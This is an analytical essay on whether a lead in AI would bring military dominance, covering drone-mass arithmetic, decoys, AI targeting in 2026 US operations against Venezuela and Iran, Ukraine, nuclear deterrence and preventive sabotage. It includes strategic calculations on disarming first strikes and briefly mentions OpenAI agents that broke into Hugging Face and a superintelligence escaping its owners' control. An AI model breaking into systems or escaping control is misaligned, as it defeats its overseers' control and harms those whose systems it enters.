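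The case also depends on the full cost of the cheap units. If both sides spend the same amount, the side with the cheaper units wins when the square of the cost ratio exceeds the quality ratio. At a cost ratio of 4.7 to 1, a crewed fighter would have to be about 22 times as good as the robot to break even. But both aircraft also need missiles, fuel and maintenance. If these cost as much per aircraft as one robot does, the cost ratio falls to 5.7 to 2, or 2.85. Its square is about 8, so a fighter nine times as good as the robot would win.

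The law holds only under certain conditions. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College's press, notes that extra forces stop helping once they have no room to move and fire. The law also fails if gunners shell an area without aiming at particular targets. A larger force then gives them more to hit, so its strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. The table shows how 100 expensive units of quality 9 would fare in each case.

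| Cheap units they face | Survivors with aimed fire | Survivors with unaimed fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75 expensive | 78 expensive |
| 300 | None | 67 expensive |
| 470 | 362 cheap | 48 expensive |
| 1,000 | 954 cheap | 100 cheap |

A skilled commander also tries to fight the enemy force one part at a time. If 300 cheap units arrive in three separate groups of 100, the expensive force can beat each group in turn and still have about 82 units left, even with aimed fire. Cheap drones that lack the range to reach the enemy add no strength, which is a serious limit in the Pacific. Identical drones also share the same flaws, so a single hack or a new kind of jamming might disable the whole fleet.

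This contest favours whoever can manufacture the most, which today is China. An AI lead could make each drone better, but making drones four times as good helps only as much as doubling their number. The AI leader would therefore also need factories, or enough time for its AI to build them.

### Hiding against finding

*Military Deception*, a 2019 commentary by Geist and Blumenthal in War on the Rocks, argued that AI was helping the side that hides, although American military planners have hoped for decades that better sensors and computers would let them see everything on the battlefield. The commentary introduced the idea of "fog of war machines", automated planners that decide how to mislead the enemy. Geist later co-wrote the RAND report, which develops the idea.

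A transformative AI system could direct swarms of decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage and transmit large amounts of fake radio traffic. It could also add signs of forgery to genuine messages, so that the enemy's software learns to classify real ones as fake. Armies have used some of these deceptions before, as when the Allies invented armies before D-Day, but they relied on a few talented people, and AI could let them do it continuously.

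Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers among 900 decoys, and the attacker's AI recognises 95% of the launchers but mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. The AI will flag 95 launchers and 90 decoys, so about half the attacker's strikes will hit a launcher. With 9,000 decoys, it will flag 900 of them, and only about one strike in ten will hit a launcher. The attacker could restore the original odds by cutting the AI's error rate on decoys to 1%. A large lead in AI might achieve that, but another 81,000 decoys would cancel the gain. The outcome therefore depends on whether the defender can build convincing decoys more cheaply than the attacker can destroy them.

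The RAND team gives two reasons why even a superintelligence could not detect everything. The first is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because delivery companies solve NP-hard routing problems well enough every day without finding the perfect answer. The second, more persuasive reason is that a superintelligence cannot analyse information that the sensors never collected.

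Hiding favours the defender if its assets can be moved or duplicated, but airfields, ports and refineries are fixed in place. An invasion fleet is also hard to hide, so better detection could help a defender stop one.

### Command and cyber defence

The RAND team predicts that *mission command*, the system in which senior commanders set goals and local units decide how to reach them, will survive the adoption of AI. It doesn't expect a single machine to direct every unit, or swarms that decide for themselves to replace command. A platoon knows what is behind the next wall and headquarters knows where the reserves are, and making either one more intelligent doesn't remove that difference. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want AI to condense field reports on their way up and turn them into short, usable guidance on the way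 down.

Armies that already trust their junior officers have an advantage in command, whether or not they lead in AI. If the enemy is jamming communications, a side that can run a good model on board each drone also has an advantage.

Cyber conflict favors attackers because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could eventually reverse this advantage by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws. Recent tests of AI hacking suggest that the leader's attackers may have the advantage until armies replace their old software. An army that relies on AI also gives its enemy a new target, since an intruder who takes over the AI guarding a network controls the network.

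### Why better technology seldom decides wars

Three of the four contests can favour someone other than the AI leader. Burdette and colleagues conclude that exploiting AI will be as much an organisational challenge as a technological one.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz applies his theory of *adoption capacity* to AI. According to the theory, how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money includes the price of each weapon, which is lower if the technology is already sold commercially. The organisational change is hardest when the innovation alters what a force sees as its main job or threatens the status of the people who run it.

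Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The British fleet was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it first imagined carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies worked out how to fight with carriers by using them as floating airfields, which changed naval warfare.

Cheap drones take little money to adopt, but an air force led by fighter pilots would have to change a great deal to use them. By Horowitz's reasoning, poorer countries and armed groups should be able to adopt them quickly, while the strongest air forces struggle to. If military AI came mainly from secret defence research, or needed computing power that only the richest could afford, the first to develop it would keep the advantage for longer. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, which does one task. A more capable system could advise a general on how to reorganise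 his forces, but he might still reject advice to abolish his own command.

The American armed forces are still at an early stage of adopting AI. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published in August 2026, found that they mostly use narrow tools that help people process data for tasks such as intelligence and targeting. It predicts that autonomous drones and other physical systems will spread more slowly. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, add that the Pentagon will have to keep changing its culture to become more agile. Funding is also uncertain. President Trump has asked for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before, but the bill lacks the Democratic votes it needs in the Senate, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026).

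### Two readings of the Gulf War

The best-known apparent exception is the Gulf War of 1991, which Aschenbrenner uses to illustrate what a technological lead can do. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed the usual lesson, arguing that the coalition's technology was decisive because Iraqi troops were unskilled. Many Iraqi crews parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which revealed their positions and couldn't stop a shell, and posted too few lookouts to warn of an attack. American thermal sights and long-range guns made these mistakes disastrous. Biddle also pointed out that US Marines in tanks of a 1960s design suffered very few losses, so the newest equipment can't be the whole explanation.

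The opposing view is that technology caused Iraq's defeat. Before the ground war began, more than five weeks of bombing had cut supplies to the Iraqi army and driven many of its soldiers to desert. Aircraft with infrared sensors found tanks buried in the sand. American crews hit Iraqi tanks at night and in dust storms, when the Iraqi crews could not see their attackers. Better training could have helped the Iraqis only to a limited extent against an enemy they couldn't see, so on this view their poor skills made the defeat more lopsided but did not cause it.

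If Biddle is right, the leader in AI could crush a badly trained army but would have a much harder time against one that disperses, hides and digs in properly. If the opposing reading is right, a big enough lead would defeat any army. Both sides were arguing about a technological gap of 20 or 30 years. Skill would matter less if the gap were centuries, as Amodei imagines. AI might also make skill easier to acquire. A mediocre army might learn where to put its tanks from a good AI adviser, even one that was not the best in the world.

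### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to stand trial. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation, but left open what the model had done. The raid achieved its tactical aim but left the government largely intact under Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. That aim was narrow enough for special forces to achieve in a night, and they might well have done so without AI.

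### Targeting in Iran

AI had a much larger and better documented role in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System combined satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and more than 150 other sources, and produced over 1,000 strike options on the first day, according to NDTV's *Let AI Do It* (2026). Claude let officers question the system in ordinary language, but people still decided when to fire.

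American forces did strike quickly, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, as saying that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that warnings of threats had reached pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. These figures are for single steps, and NDTV puts the whole sequence from finding a target to destroying it at a few hours, down from as many as 72.

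Other claims deserve more caution. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. He concluded that AI made American troops 50 times as productive as the enemy. His planning figures imply a gain of at least 1,300-fold over 2003, so the 50-fold figure must measure something else. He gave no data to support either claim. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that five weeks into the Iran war, the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on how well Maven had performed.

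The pace of strikes suggests that choosing targets soon stopped being what limited the campaign. By NDTV's count, American forces had hit just over 2,000 targets after six days, which works out to about 200 a day after the first day. Newsmax cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Maven had offered more than 1,000 options in one day, and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. After the first day, the limit may have been aircraft, munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Axios reporting that by July Cooper was telling Washington the target list "had been mostly exhausted".

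Faster targeting also left less time to catch mistakes. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could simply speed up this kind of error. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm there.

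Tactically, the campaign did enormous damage. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Degrading that ability is a modest standard, however. On 1 March, American and allied forces intercepted most of a wave of Iranian attacks, but one of the few weapons that got through, an undetected drone, killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait.

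### The Strait of Hormuz

The political results were much worse for the United States. Before the war, ships passed freely through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's energy supplies. Iran responded to the attack by disrupting that traffic, which gave the United States a new aim of restoring the free passage that had existed in February.

In June, Iran and the United States agreed to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, 2026). Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called the waiver a major American concession. The deal soon broke down. On 12 July, American forces struck Iran again after it hit a container ship, and Tehran said it had closed the strait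 once more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran, Oman continue discussions on safe shipping through Hormuz*.

The strait was still dangerous in early December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that a British naval centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and that Iran says it will keep the strait closed until the United States and its allies meet seven conditions. The US Navy is blockading Iranian ports in return and has turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels. Trump says he no longer needs an agreement, because the blockade is choking Iran's economy.

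Figures on how much traffic gets through the Strait of Hormuz conflict sharply. International Business Times' *Iran Vows Waterway Will Never Return to Pre-War Status* cites data showing that only three vessels crossed on 8 November, about 4% of normal. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* relays a US military statement that more than 4,000 commercial ships had crossed under American protection in recent months. That equals about 53 days of normal traffic, spread over a longer period. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated that oil flows from the region had nearly returned to pre-war levels in October before falling by about 20% in early November. Pipelines that bypass the strait and transfers between ships outside it can keep oil moving even when few vessels cross, and some crews may switch off their tracking signals.

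The United States has kept much of the oil moving, but it hasn't restored free passage or won a settlement. Fast targeting was poorly suited to restoring free passage. Iran can close a shipping lane with only enough mines, drones and missiles to make shipowners and insurers afraid of the next voyage. American forces have to find nearly all of those weapons to reopen it, along a coast where Iran can hide small launchers and boats. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

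This does not prove that AI failed, since the United States might have done worse without it. It also does not show what a far more capable system could do. A state with millions of autonomous patrol boats and interceptors might clear the strait by watching every metre of it, but the United States had no such fleet in 2026. Iran can also threaten the data centres that AI depends on, and the head of its national security council has said that it will attack American-owned ones in the Middle East if the United States strikes again.

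### Drones in Ukraine

Neither army in Ukraine has had anything like American air superiority, and both have used drones on a huge scale. Much of what analysts called a drone revolution in the war's first two years involved little AI. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre reported after a visit that people still flew most of the drones remotely, so the drones depended on a radio link. Both armies have since controlled drones through long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed, and used software to guide some drones through the last part of their flight.

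Drones had large but local tactical effects. They let small units find and hit vehicles and soldiers previously out of their reach, at a fraction of a missile's price. RAND describes them as a cheap complement to artillery, which provided most of the massed firepower in the war.

By early 2024, drones had not settled anything politically. CNAS (2024) attributed this partly to how quickly each side copied the other. Many of the parts were commercial, so Russian forces soon had their own versions of Ukraine's improvised attack drones, while Ukraine tried to match Russia's military models. A drone that gave one side an advantage in spring might be copied or effectively jammed by autumn. Horowitz predicted this kind of rapid diffusion for technology with a commercial base.

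The two sides could copy each other's drones only because both could buy similar parts and understand the other's designs. A leader whose drones relied on a secret model and scarce chips would be harder to imitate, though the enemy could still study wreckage from the battlefield. Even a stalemate was valuable to Ukraine, the smaller country, because it might otherwise have lost the war. Technology that helps the weaker side keep fighting reduces the stronger side's dominance, even if it doesn't bring victory.

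### From a design to a fielded force

An AI that invented a better weapon would give its owner only a design, and getting a design into combat can take years, as the two fighters in the RAND example show. American engineers built a P-51 prototype within about four months of a British order in 1940, but the aircraft did not see combat until 1942, and the D model arrived in 1944. German engineers began work on the Me 262 in 1939 and got it into combat five years later. Germany lacked the heat-resistant metals that jet engines need, so its engines often wore out within 25 flying hours. Peacetime projects take longer. The United States chose the F-35 in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready in 2015.

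Superintelligent AI could greatly shorten the design work by testing thousands of versions in simulation, choosing parts that factories already make and writing the flight software. It might also have found alloys that would have made the Me 262's engines last longer. Autonomous aircraft would remove one of the slowest stages, the years spent training pilots.

Other stages would shrink less. Engineers have to fly a real aircraft in real weather, and explosives must survive months of heat and vibration tests before anyone can safely store thousands of them. Factories need machine tools, which other factories have to make. An AI also can't accurately simulate an enemy's secret jammer without information about it, so some flaws will appear only in combat. Officers have to learn what the weapon can do and trust it enough to plan around it.

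The effect of these delays depends on the length of the lead. Suppose a country starts making a new type of drone at a rate of 10,000 a month and doubles that rate every six months. With a seven-month lead, about the average gap between American and Chinese models, it would have roughly 108,000 drones before its rival started. With a three-year lead, it would have about 5.5 million. If design and testing took the first six months, the seven-month lead would yield fewer than 11,000 drones, a reduction of 90%, and the three-year lead would yield 2.7 million, a reduction of about half. If AI cut those six months to a few weeks, the country with the short lead would gain proportionally more, although its force would still be small.

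The fastest gains would come from new software for weapons already in service. An army could load a better targeting or navigation program in days if the weapons had the chips to run it and commanders were willing to skip most of the testing. A superpower with thousands of aircraft and missiles could use an AI lead this way almost at once, but a laboratory or a small country with the same model would first have to acquire an arsenal.

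## Nuclear deterrence and preventive action by rivals

Iran could not keep American aircraft out of its airspace, but it had no nuclear weapons. A country with nuclear weapons could lose every conventional battle and still destroy the winner's cities. A leader in AI that wanted dominance over Russia or China would first have to remove that threat.

The threat depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Governments preserve it by keeping some weapons where an enemy can't reach them. The United States has bombers and keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places.

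A government with a secure second-strike capability can resist a much stronger rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the podcast 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits to what Washington can make Moscow do. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, had argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI would probably not remove those limits. In Winter-Levy's account, the winner of a contest between nuclear powers is usually the side that cares more about the outcome and will run the greater risk of escalation.

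### The disarming calculation

Strategists call an attack that destroys an enemy's whole arsenal a *splendid first strike*. If the enemy has 100 launchers, and the attacker has the same independent probability of destroying each one, the probability of destroying all of them is that number raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
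|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even a 99% success rate, which would be astonishing in most military operations, would leave a 63% chance that the enemy could retaliate after a first strike on its nuclear forces. One surviving submarine may be enough, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

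Real launchers share equipment and routines, so their chances of survival are not fully independent. If all 100 used a radio that the attacker's AI had learned to trace, the attacker could locate them all. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of having found such a weakness and being able to destroy every launcher, and otherwise has a separate 90% chance of destroying each one. Each launcher still has a 95% chance of destruction overall, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 50%. AI is good at finding hidden patterns in large amounts of data, so a shared weakness is probably its most realistic route to a disarming strike. Defenders guard against this by using several types of launcher, with different radios and software.

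The attacker also has to be confident before it fires. To be 95% sure that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row, and nobody can test on the enemy's real launchers. Suppose a president's advisers think there is a three-in-four chance that the AI's estimate of a 99.9% success rate per launcher is right, and a one-in-four chance that an unknown countermeasure reduces the rate to 95%. The chance of succeeding against every launcher then falls from 90% to 68%. Lalwani doubted that a president would simply believe a claim that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

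Specialists disagree about whether a strike that destroyed only part of an arsenal would be worth anything. Winter-Levy said most academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that thinks a vulnerable arsenal still deters, because leaders will not accept even a small risk of retaliation. The American government has long favoured *damage limitation*, which rests on the view that losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20. A government that thinks this way might find an imperfect AI system useful, at least for making its threats more believable.

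### Submarines and trucks

A submarine on patrol could be anywhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining many weak clues. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic sensor might detect the disturbance from a steel hull, and a satellite might image a slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol between the sensors. But most such drones have short endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. An ocean-wide network would need an enormous number of them, some in waters where the defending country could remove or sabotage them. The defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines near home, where its own sensors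 can help protect them. Winter-Levy cited a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

The Cold War shows that a defender can fall behind for a time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But the Navy was never good enough to destroy them all at once.

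Missile trucks are easier targets for AI. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can read, and a model can learn to recognise the trucks from photographs of military parades. The attacker must then hit a truck that may be moving. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could travel 30 kilometres in the half hour or so that a long-range missile takes to arrive. If one warhead destroys trucks within three kilometres, the attacker would need at least 100 warheads to cover everywhere the truck could have gone. If the missile took only ten minutes to arrive, the area would be a ninth as large. Roads narrow the search further, and the attacker might need only one or two warheads if an AI could follow the truck and steer the missile in flight.

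The defender has many cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks and move the real ones at night or under cloud. Doubling the trucks' speed quadruples the area an attacker must search in open country. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down the satellites.

The best-known case against this confidence predates today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that technology is already making arsenals harder to hide and protect. According to King's College London's summary of a talk by Lieber, accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatens concealment. Lieber and Press therefore want the United States to improve its ability to attack other countries' arsenals and to avoid reducing its own. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas reply in *Correspondence* (2019) that the argument has no valid technical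 basis for American submarines. Their objection is strong for the United States but less reassuring for a country that keeps most of its warheads on land.

### Command systems

An attacker that couldn't find the weapons might try to stop anyone from ordering their use. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts or break into the computers, and Winter-Levy considered hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command. But AI would not help against some parts of the network, such as a bunker 700 metres underground, which is easy to find but might survive even a direct nuclear hit.

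Hackers would also struggle to test their attack beforehand, a problem that spoiled Sandworm's second attack on Ukraine's grid. A nuclear command network is far more secret than a substation, so building a replica would require more guesswork. Testing on the real network might look like the start of a war. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, adds in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that even AGI would have no reliable way into computers with no outside connection. Stuxnet did reach isolated computers in Iran, but an attacker who has to disable a whole network at a chosen minute can't depend on a single route that happens to work.

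Killing a country's leaders or cutting off their communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Hacking would probably help most by delaying a response while the attacker hunted for the remaining launchers.

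### Missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has less than half an hour to detect the launch, track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. It might stop a single missile but would struggle against hundreds. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block a North Korean attack but not a Russian one.

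AI could help missile defences predict flight paths more accurately and tell warheads from decoys. But the enemy decides what the AI can learn from its missile tests, and could deliberately make those tests misleading. It could also avoid the defences altogether, for example by smuggling a bomb into a port or using a weapon like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that supposedly travels thousands of miles.

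Aschenbrenner's answer is to mass-produce interceptors, with thousands for every enemy missile. If each interceptor had an independent 50% chance of hitting its target, firing 10 at each target would let through about one in 1,000, and firing 20 would let through about one in a million. Firing 20 at each of 1,000 warheads and 10,000 decoys would take 220,000 interceptors. But a manoeuvre that defeated one interceptor would probably defeat the other 19, so many more targets could get through.

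An attacker could prevent retaliation even if neither its first strike nor its missile defences were perfect. Suppose a first strike destroys each of 100 launchers with 95% probability, every surviving launcher fires one single-warhead missile, and the defences stop each warhead with 90% probability. The chance that nothing gets through is 61%, whereas the chance that the first strike alone destroys every launcher is 0.6%. With four warheads on each missile, the 61% falls to 18%. This combined effect is the best reason to take seriously the warning in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) that a large AI lead could undermine deterrence. However, the attacker would need all of its systems to work together on the first attempt.

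### Whether the defender would have time

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones to enter enemy territory undetected and sabotage nuclear weapons. He also expects inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't rule this out. They think the outcome depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than rivals can respond.

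Building millions of underwater sensors or hundreds of thousands of interceptors would take years, and rivals would see the factories by satellite. An AI that extracted more from data the leader already collected would give them no such warning. A rival's missile trucks could become vulnerable without its knowledge, and the leader might have a few months in which to attack. But the leader would have to trust the system and plan a war around it in that time, and armies rarely adopt even ordinary software that quickly.

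The defender can respond without matching the leader's AI. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, increasing the number of launchers from 100 to 300 cuts the chance that none survives from 37% to 5%. Other precautions are more dangerous. Launcher trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears for its command network may let local officers decide when to launch. Defense Priorities notes that small nuclear states may have an incentive to "go early and go massively" before they lose their weapons. A partial ability to disarm a rival could therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving the AI leader dominance.

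A lead of a few months looks too short to overcome the nuclear deterrent of a country with hundreds of well-hidden missiles. A lead of several years in superintelligence, with the factories to exploit it, might be enough, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. That four-year monopoly was longer than the three-year leads that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind.

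The early US nuclear arsenal was smaller than people believed at the time. According to official figures released decades later, the United States had two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender by itself, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

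Some American leaders, including Secretary of State James Byrnes, nevertheless hoped that the bomb would make Moscow more accommodating. When Byrnes attended a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing.

| What Washington wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Freely elected governments in eastern Europe | Communists took control, ending with Czechoslovakia in February 1948 |
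| International control of atomic energy on American terms | The Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own bomb |
| Soviet troops out of northern Iran | They left in May 1946, after diplomatic pressure and an oil agreement with Iran |
| An end to the blockade of West Berlin | Stalin lifted it in May 1949, after almost 11 months of airlift |
| No Soviet attack on western Europe | None came, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever planned one |

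America's nuclear monopoly may have helped to protect western Europe, but it did little to change Soviet behaviour in places the Soviet army already occupied. Stalin kept a large army within reach of America's allies and pressed his scientists to build a bomb quickly. Any country that falls behind in AI could likewise threaten its rival's allies while rushing to catch up.

The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect test because Washington never told Moscow to give up eastern Europe or face atomic attack. Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and thought the public would not accept an unprovoked nuclear strike. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the monopoly. Japan surrendered within days of the two atomic bombings, but it was already losing and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it.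 Historians still argue about which event mattered most.

Atomic bombs were also too destructive for most purposes. A threat to destroy Moscow over an election in Romania was hard to believe. AI could give its owner more precise tools, such as drones that disable one airfield or capture one minister, and a government might credibly threaten to use these in smaller disputes. The failure of atomic diplomacy is therefore weaker evidence that AI coercion would fail than it first appears.

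### What nuclear threats have achieved since

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2013) examines 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, and states without them about 32%. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for extracting concessions, because using them to seize something would have such serious consequences for the attacker that the threat isn't credible.

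The difference does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because nuclear powers may demand more or pick harder targets, and the data omit countries that give in before anyone threatens them. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads won more often. His result suggests that nuclear superiority can give a state some advantage even when its opponent could retaliate, which would help an AI leader that had weakened a rival's arsenal without destroying it.

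The United States and South Korea have also been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though their combined economy is about 1,000 times as large.

Weisiger doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not because it lacked military strength. AI propaganda might not help much, since no wording can persuade people to act against their deepest interests. People who suspected that every friendly message came from the occupier's AI might resist harder.

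These examples are less informative about an occupier that could stay indefinitely. American forces left Afghanistan partly because voters no longer accepted the deaths and expense of staying. A state that could police a country with cheap robots would face less pressure to leave, and might not care whether the inhabitants accepted its rule. Weisiger's argument is stronger for a leader that wants willing cooperation, or wants results without occupying another country.

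### Sabotage before the lead is complete

A country that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to act before it did. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage any rival's bid for an AI monopoly. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Other states would act whether they expected the rival to lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or to keep control and gain power over them. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. The three hope that the prospect of sabotage will deter anyone from seeking a monopoly.

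The idea of preventive sabotage assumes that a weaker country can still do damage, which is reasonable because data centres depend on an exposed power supply. If the leader were seven months ahead and each successful attack delayed it by two months, four would erase the lead, provided the rival kept working at the same pace.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise several objections, and Mazarr restates the case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that the threat of preventive action is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Sabotaging one training run is far easier, but the owner can restart it.

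Detection is a harder problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Suppose also that spies would detect this 90% of the time if it were true, but would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it were not. A government that attacked after an alarm would have only a 32% chance of being right about the danger.

There is also no obvious red line. Missiles were either in Cuba or not, but AI has improved in small steps, and faster in some skills than in others. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive the same way, with no single moment that would justify a war. If progress instead accelerates suddenly, the crucial step might happen inside a data centre that looks no different from outside.

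The threat of attack could also encourage the rush to superintelligence that it is meant to prevent. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to stop them, which gives it a motive to hurry and to hide its progress. The rivals would then watch for the smallest sign of a breakthrough. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Accidents would add to the danger. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for sabotage.

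Critics such as Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, have questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare attacks on it as part of their normal work. It also treats a bid for dominance through superintelligence as a possible act of war, so that sabotage would be self-defence. The reply is more convincing about espionage than about attack, because agencies prepare many operations that no president or party leader ever approves.

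Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. The Soviet Union, when it was behind in developing the bomb, stole the secrets of the Manhattan Project but did not try to attack it. A government trailing a strong rival in AI would probably start with theft and deniable interference, which could shorten the rival's lead without ending the race.

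### Whether a race makes sense

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat nuclear deterrence. They argue that racing to build it would still be irrational, because the same assumption makes the race more dangerous. Rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was complete. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner if it escaped control. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's institutions.

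They think a racing country could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, couldn't detect the project, or believed they could win. If rivals didn't understand the stakes, they would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either. Hiding a project that needs huge data centres is difficult. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and leaves no time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can steal the project's secrets will keep pace, while those who can't will have more reason to attack.

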